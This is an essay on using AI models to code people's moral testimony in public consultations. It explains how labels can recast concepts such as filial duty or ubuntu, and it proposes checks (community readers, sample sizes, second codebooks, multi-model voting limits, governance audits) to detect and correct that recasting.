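A real case of apparent consensus appears in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had each described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. One researcher coded every answer with an adapted list of values that draws on Schwartz's theory. The researcher coded 729 answers (49%) as "Truthful", and no other value exceeded 23%.

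Most of the 729 only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more wanted different things:

- information from all sides, so that users can form their own opinions
- reliable sources, preferably with the backing of experts
- findings that have gone through peer review or fact-checking
- knowledge that is unpopular or politically incorrect

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these ideas of truth "potentially incompatible". They are right that a model can't always satisfy both someone who trusts expert consensus and someone who suspects it of hiding things. But they don't count how many people held each view, so the 49% might include several large groups or one large group and a few small ones. The people who wrote only "accurate" may also have meant much the same thing.

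The code keeps the respondents' own idea, so this is merging, not recasting. Another code in the study, "National Security, Family", merges even more. It applied to 21% of answers, including requests to keep content age-appropriate, refuse to help terrorists and protect humanity from AI.

For each value a person mentioned, the researcher recorded whether that person wanted it, rejected it or had mixed feelings. This preserved one kind of disagreement that a simpler count would have hidden. "Influential", the code for AI that pushes users towards a position, came up in 282 answers (19%), and 265 of those people were against it. Counting only mentions would have made it look like a fairly popular wish.

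A model assigned codes to the same answers more readily than the researcher did, so its counts were higher. If a team had used the model alone, more people would have appeared to share the same values. The model and the researcher agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.51 on the full set), but so did two human coders on a tenth of the answers (0.49).

The study can't show how ideas of truth differ between moral traditions, because all the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say, few parts of the Global South were represented. They do cite an earlier comparison of three countries, in which people broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants understood accessibility in terms of the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants understood it as personalisation.

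### When different reasons make a real agreement

Much of political life depends on people being able to agree for different reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always hold different religions and philosophies. He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which they accept the same basic political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. The 100 residents could form such a consensus on a law against neglecting old people. The son, the believer and the neighbour who cares about welfare could each support it sincerely, and would keep supporting it even if their own side grew stronger.

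Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995) that judges with different theories of law often agree on how to decide a case without settling which theory is right. He also described the reverse, where people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. A council can act on the first kind of agreement, such as agreement to pay for medicine. But if 100% of residents value "the dignity of older people", their agreement doesn't help the council decide what to do about care homes.

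The best-known example of agreement on rights without agreement on the reasons for them is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. While diplomats were drafting it, UNESCO asked thinkers from many countries for their views on human rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. Gandhi replied to UNESCO that he had learned from his mother to derive rights from duties well performed, so he could support a list of rights while putting duty first.

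In "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor suggested that cultures could agree on norms of conduct while justifying them differently. He gave the example of reforming Buddhists in Thailand who based human rights on non-violence. But he thought people should go on to learn one another's reasons, because no agreement settles everything in advance, and people who understand and respect each other's outlook have a better chance of renewing an agreement.

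This defence covers some cases of recasting. Peng-chun Chang, China's delegate, wanted to add a Confucian idea alongside "reason" in the Declaration's first article. He translated it literally as "two-man-mindedness", an awareness of other people. The English text has "conscience", which changes the idea a good deal, since many readers would take it to mean a private inner voice. But Chang knew that the other delegates had different philosophies, he took part in the debate, and he accepted the result.

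But nobody showed the invented son the code "dignity of older people" or asked whether he accepted it. Participants on Polis do accept or reject the exact wording, but since they can't reply to one another, they may assume that everyone who agreed did so for the same reason they did. It seems enough that the report doesn't lead participants or the council to believe this. Requiring all participants to know everyone else's reasons would be too strict, since people support laws every day without asking their neighbours why.

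Even when people openly agree on a text, their agreement fails once someone uses it to settle a case they would decide differently. Saudi Arabia abstained from the United Nations vote on the Declaration after objecting to the freedom to change one's religion. It did not object in this way to many of the other articles, but this one settled a question that the country would have answered differently. The vote recorded Saudi Arabia's abstention, whereas the 55 residents who oppose paid care homes are counted as part of the 100%.

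The demand for truthful AI has the same limit. Nearly all of the 729 people would presumably want a model to stop inventing book titles, one of the errors that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found when they checked 50 conversations from the same project. A company could rely on that agreement to fix such errors, whatever each person means by truth, but not to decide how a model should discuss vaccines. In one conversation, a user asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and considered the model's correct answers propaganda.

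## Checking for recasting and correcting it

A team can look for recasting before it publishes a percentage. It needs a sample of the answers and some time from people who understand them. Researchers have tried several of the five checks below separately, but no study described here ran all five on moral testimony.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Community readers code a sample without seeing the model's codes | Duties that the model codes as rights, harm or autonomy, and the reverse | Recasting that the codebook forces on readers and model alike |
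| A second reader interprets the label or summary without the original | Labels and summaries that imply a different duty or reason | Sentences that the first reader misunderstood |
| The team compares residual codes across languages | A list that suits one language's answers badly | Answers that fit a heading for the wrong reason |
| Participants review the summary of their own words | Reasons that only the speaker can confirm | Changes that the speaker overlooks, and everyone who doesn't reply |
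| The team recounts under a second codebook | Agreement that depends on the choice of headings | Faults common to both counts, such as a bad translation |

### How many statements to read

For the first check, the team builds a separate confusion matrix for each language, like the one described earlier. If the community readers write a label in their own words before opening the codebook, the team can also see which duties have no heading in it.

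The number of statements depends on how precise the error rate has to be. For a random sample, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose the team expects the model to recast 40% of statements about filial duty and wants an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true rate. It needs 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 92.2, or 93 statements. For a margin of five points, it needs 369. A team that can't predict the rate can assume 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, and needs 97 statements for a 10-point margin.

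These figures are for one concept in one language, so four concepts in five languages would take 1,860 statements. Even then, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two languages could be due to chance, because both rates are uncertain.

*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which describes a method for labelling English grammar, sets a target margin of error of one percentage point. With a 40% error rate, meeting that target would take about 9,200 statements per concept, and community readers will probably disagree with one another by more than a point. The method also samples each part of a collection in proportion to its size. In a consultation with 9,000 answers in English and 300 in Wolof, a proportional sample of 930 would include only 30 in Wolof. A team that wants an error rate for each language should sample the same number of answers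 from each.

Finding the 93 statements can take longer than coding them. If one answer in ten expresses filial duty, readers have to go through about 930 random answers. Reading only the answers that the model labelled as duty would be quicker but would miss every answer the model recast. *The As-If Machine* (2026) compared a model's yes-or-no coding of 200 survey responses with that of two people. It warns that choosing cases by the model's label can inflate agreement, so it gives separate results for 100 responses drawn at random. Those results were very uncertain because each person found only 9 to 13 positive cases among the 100.

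In the same study, the model's codes more closely matched those of the person who had turned the codebook into its prompt. That person's reading of the codebook may have influenced the instructions. At least one community reader should therefore have no part in writing the prompt.

The matrix can also help improve the prompt. *The Quantum Technology Job Market* (2025) used one to find a model's errors in coding job adverts and then reworded the model's instructions. A team that does this needs to measure the final error rate on new statements, because the prompt will look better than it is on the sample used to adjust it.

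### Reading the label without the sentence

For the second check, one reader uses the speaker's sentence to answer the five questions about who owes what to whom, and why. Another reader answers them from the label or summary alone. Both may answer "not stated". Their answers for the invented son might be as follows.

| Question | From his sentence | From "supports elder wellbeing" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
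| Who owes? | He does | Not stated | Lost |
| To whom? | His mother | Old people | Changed |
| On what ground? | He is her son | It is good for them | Changed |
| Can anyone waive it? | He can't | Not stated | Lost |
| What counts as a breach? | Not stated | Not stated | Same |

The team should count lost and changed answers separately, since a lost answer is an omission and a changed one is recasting.

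The reader who sees only the label should resemble the people who will use the report, such as a council officer. Someone who knows the tradition might see "elder wellbeing", guess that a son was talking about xiao, and fill in the duty that the label leaves out without noticing.

Two people who read the same sentence will also sometimes disagree about what the duty is based on, so the team needs a second reader of the originals. If the two readers of the originals disagree on 10 of 93 statements, while a reader of the originals and a reader of the labels disagree on 45, most of those 45 disagreements come from the label.

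### Residual codes, participants and a second codebook

The third check takes little extra work because the team already has the counts. A low residual rate is harder to interpret than a high one, since the model may have put answers under headings that don't fit. The team can test for this on the community readers' sample. If the readers leave 15% of the Zulu answers without a heading and the model leaves 3%, the model is forcing answers into headings.

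Answers that a model hesitates over are also worth reading. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two AI coders could choose "undecidable". When either did so, or the two disagreed, the coding was right only 60% of the time on average.

The wording of the question matters in the fourth check. If asked "Is this a fair summary?", the son might politely say yes and accept "prefers this to a care home" because the summary also asks for the money he needs. He is less likely to do that if asked "Does this give your reason for looking after her?" His correction should be kept alongside the first version, because people sometimes change their minds when they read their own words. Participants should also see the group summary, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that such summaries tend to under-represent minority opinions.

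Researchers sometimes consult a committee instead of the participants. For *Indigenous Service Provider Perspectives of an Online Education Module*, a Canadian study of training on family violence, a non-Indigenous assistant coded the interviews. The lead author then presented the findings aloud to an Indigenous community's youth wellness committee and wrote down its comments. Although a committee can notice when a duty is described oddly, it can't know what an individual speaker meant.

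For the fifth check, the team should write the second codebook, preferably with people from the communities concerned, before it sees any results. Otherwise the team may be tempted to adjust the headings until the result holds. The invented figures below show a possible outcome.

| Claim | First codebook | Second codebook | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council should help to pay for medicine | 90% | 88% | Yes |
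| Old people should choose who looks after them | 68% | 41% | No |

The council can act on the first claim but should not report the second as a majority view. The team should also run the first codebook twice. Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, note that a model's outputs can vary slightly even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. If a second run moves the figures by two points, a two-point difference between codebooks is not evidence that the codebook changed the result. Salgado and colleagues also recommend archiving every output with its prompt and settings. The team can then apply the earlier correction formula to the results from both codebooks, using each language's own error rates.

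### Why a vote among models is a weak safeguard

A cheaper method is to have several models code every answer and accept the majority label. This helps only if the models make different mistakes and are right more often than wrong. Suppose three models each recast 40% of statements about filial duty. The majority would recast 35% if the models' errors were independent, but still 40% if they always failed on the same statements. If each model recast 60% and their errors were independent, the majority would recast 65%.

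In practice, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

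*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't reliably identify which one.

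Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of models is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a second set, their average accuracy was 71%, and their combined vote was 68% accurate.

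Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains however many models vote, as long as their errors are correlated. By the formula above, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, which is fewer than five at a correlation of 0.21 and fewer than two at 0.56.

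None of these tests used moral testimony. But models that code testimony with the same codebook share at least one source of error. If the codebook has no heading for family duty, all of them may choose "care". Agreement between two copies of one model is an even weaker check. Kim and Mitchell's coders both ran on GPT-4o-mini, and their agreement stayed above 0.85 even though their F1 against the correct codes ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

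Agreement between a model and outside researchers is also weak evidence that the model hasn't recast what people said. *Unequal voices*, a study of autism diagnosis among Indigenous Mixtec families, reports that an AI tool's themes were "strikingly similar" to those of the two researchers, neither of whom identifies as Mixtec. The themes may well be right, but a Mixtec reader would be better able to check them.

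Disagreement between models can still help readers find unclear answers. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share, and the community readers' sample could serve as that set.

### Keeping the source concept in the results

The simplest correction is to print the source term beside the shared label, as in "family duty (xiao)". The team should do this only where the speaker used the term or the community readers judged that it fits.

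A fuller version gives each statement a shared label and, like the separate field for reasons suggested earlier, a local code.

| Statement | Shared label | Local code |
|---|---|---|
| The son's, written in Chinese | Duty to family | Xiao: he owes it as her child, with respect as well as care |
| The farmer's | Duty to community | Ubuntu: he owes it because a person is a person through others |
| The fasting woman's | Religious duty | God's command: she owes it to God |

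*Well-being and Buen Vivir* started from the local codes. It analysed focus groups with Indigenous and non-Indigenous participants as two separate datasets and compared the codes afterwards. This kept each group's codes from shaping the other's, although somebody still had to judge which codes matched.

Two layers make the codebook longer, which may reduce accuracy, since Kim and Mitchell found that their coders did worse with longer codebooks. To limit this, the model could assign the shared label first and then see only the local definitions under that label, though a wrong shared label would rule out the right local code. Kim and Mitchell also found that accuracy fell when the codebook was much more or less technical than the text. This is a reason to write definitions in the words respondents use, and people from their communities are well placed to do that.

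In *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a study of missing and murdered Indigenous people, non-Native researchers did the first coding, and Native authors guided and reviewed it. The team treated the codebook as a "living framework" that community voices helped to shape. In a consultation that publishes percentages, the team has to recode earlier answers when it revises a definition. Otherwise the figures before and after the change measure different things.

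To publish dissent, the team reports how many readers chose each label, not only the winning label. This can be a one-line note such as "two of five readers considered this affection, not duty." In a small community, a quotation may identify the speaker, so the team should ask before printing it.

### When community members do the analysis

For *Our Relationship to Water and Experience of Water Insecurity*, five members of the Apsáalooke (Crow) tribe and a sixth person who had married into it worked with an academic partner to analyse interviews. Each of them coded independently, four met to compare codes, and a community steering committee refined the themes and checked the interpretations. This process is close to the first check, except that no model took part.

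*Reflections on the Collaborative Story Analysis Method* (Perron, Greenfield and colleagues, 2024) describes more fully what such a team can find. The researchers had interviewed 27 Indigenous people in Minnesota who used opioids. They had planned for pairs of coders to apply a codebook, but community members felt that cutting stories into excerpts didn't fit their values. Instead, the six-person team, four of whom were Indigenous, read every transcript together, page by page, and community board members spoke first.

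Many participants simply answered "no" when asked about physical and mental health struggles. Coding those answers literally would have suggested that such problems were rare. When the team read the whole transcripts, they noticed that many of the same people had described losing relatives, although nobody had asked about grief. The team saw this grief as a possible source of mental health struggles and proposed studying it further.

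No second team coded the interviews with a codebook, so the study can't show that a codebook would have missed the grief. Looking for another meaning behind a participant's "no" is also risky, since a model that decides what respondents really mean does the same thing. The team had better grounds for doing this than a model would, because several members knew the community and its services, but the participants never got to say whether the team was right.

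### Cost and the people who do the work

Checking takes up some of the time that a team hoped to save by using a model. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compared two analyses of 17 interviews with Ugandan women recovering from fistula surgery. People took about 15 hours and produced 54 codes, while a tool based on GPT-4o took 2.5 hours and produced 39. Perron and colleagues met for an hour and a half every week for five months to discuss 22 short interviews. With four to six people at each meeting, that comes to roughly 130 to 195 hours, and no one could do the same for 80,000 interviews.

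Checking a sample takes much less time. Two readers who spend two minutes on each of 93 statements need about six hours between them. If one person first has to find those statements among 930 answers, at half a minute per answer, that adds about eight hours. A large company can do this for its main languages. A town may have to check only the concept its decision depends on, and leave out percentages for languages it couldn't check.

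Suitable readers may be hard to find. In *The Pre-implementation Process of Adapting a Culturally Informed Stress Reduction Intervention*, attempts to hire an Indigenous coder failed. The two coders instead discussed their themes with Native researchers on the project, then kept, recoded or merged those themes.

People also differ in how much of this work they want to do. Some British researchers concluded that reading long transcripts was a poor use of patients' time, and proposed asking patients at the start what to look for. Williams, Etkind and colleagues (2019), members of a patient group, replied that they preferred to be more fully involved. A team can offer both levels of involvement and pay people for either. Mushkani requires compensation, because communities otherwise work unpaid and grow tired of being consulted.

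### Who may speak for a tradition

A community reader's task is to judge whether a label keeps the reason the speaker gave. The reader has no special authority over what Ubuntu requires, since Metz and Ramose both know the tradition well and disagree about it. The speaker is the better authority on his own reason, so if he has reviewed the summary of what he said, his answer should outrank the readers'.

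The choice of readers still matters, because a tradition's dissenters may have little say in who represents it. The political theorist Susan Okin argued in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) that when governments defer to a minority group, they often defer to its older men. She wanted women, especially young women, to take part in negotiations over group rights. Critics replied that she described minority cultures as more uniformly patriarchal than they are.

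In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), the philosopher Uma Narayan criticised both Western writers who treat a culture as one fixed set of values and people in India who dismiss feminists there as "Westernised". She wrote that her own feminism began with what she saw of her mother's life in the family, well before she read any feminist theory.

Suppose a woman writes in Tamil, "I have a right to leave my husband's house." Her answer is correctly coded as "rights", and a panel of elders who called that code foreign and moved her answer to "family duty" would be recasting it. Communities should be able to add codes and rewrite definitions, but no panel should be able to remove a code that respondents' words support. Including readers of different ages, sexes and social positions on the panel makes such a removal less likely, and publishing their disagreements lets others see when it happens.

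A team that has learned to look for duty may unintentionally make the opposite error and find duty in answers that don't express it, especially answers from countries the team thinks of as collectivist. If a woman in Dakar writes "I fast because it clears my head", she has given a personal reason, and labeling it "religious duty" would recast it.

Readers can detect this with the confusion matrix if they also code about 93 statements that give personal reasons. The model in the earlier example coded 40% of duty statements as autonomy and 5% of autonomy statements as duty. Suppose adding headings for duty changes these rates to 15% and 20%. The model makes fewer errors overall, but its results now lean slightly toward duty. The team can also give the model the same sentence twice, once marked as coming from Senegal and once from Sweden. If the code changes, the country label is affecting the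 coding, and the team should remove it from the prompt.

### Mushkani's audit

The checks test whether meanings were preserved, but they don't show who could have changed the headings. Mushkani proposes an audit called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance to examine that. The auditor collects documents on five dimensions and records each as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown. The result for an invented town's consultation might look like this.

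| Dimension | Question | Evidence in the town | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can residents contest the headings? | The council published its codebook but has no procedure for changing it | Partially documented |
| Epistemic inclusion | Which kinds of knowledge count? | Records show that paid residents tested the headings in their own languages | Documented |
| Procedural authority | Do residents have power, or only a voice? | Officials had no duty to respond to objections | Absent |
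| Evaluation pluralism | Does the report preserve disagreement? | It gives one percentage per heading | Absent |
| Lifecycle accountability | Who is responsible after publication? | The auditor could not find out | Unknown |

In the audit, Mushkani distinguishes documents from authority. A published codebook doesn't show that anyone could revise it, and a workshop doesn't show that residents had power unless its conclusions were binding or officials had to answer them. Mushkani also distinguishes being consulted from helping to design the categories, and both from the right to appeal or to stop a release.

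A town could do well on all five dimensions and still use a model that codes filial duty as personal choice, so the audit can't replace the community readers. Mushkani developed it from existing literature, 11 expert interviews and the three urban design cases, and says it is not a validated instrument. There is no evidence yet that two auditors would reach the same verdicts, or that using the audit improves any decision. Auditors who disagree are meant to record the disagreement rather than average their verdicts. For now, the audit is better used as a list of documents to ask for than to certify that a consultation was fair.
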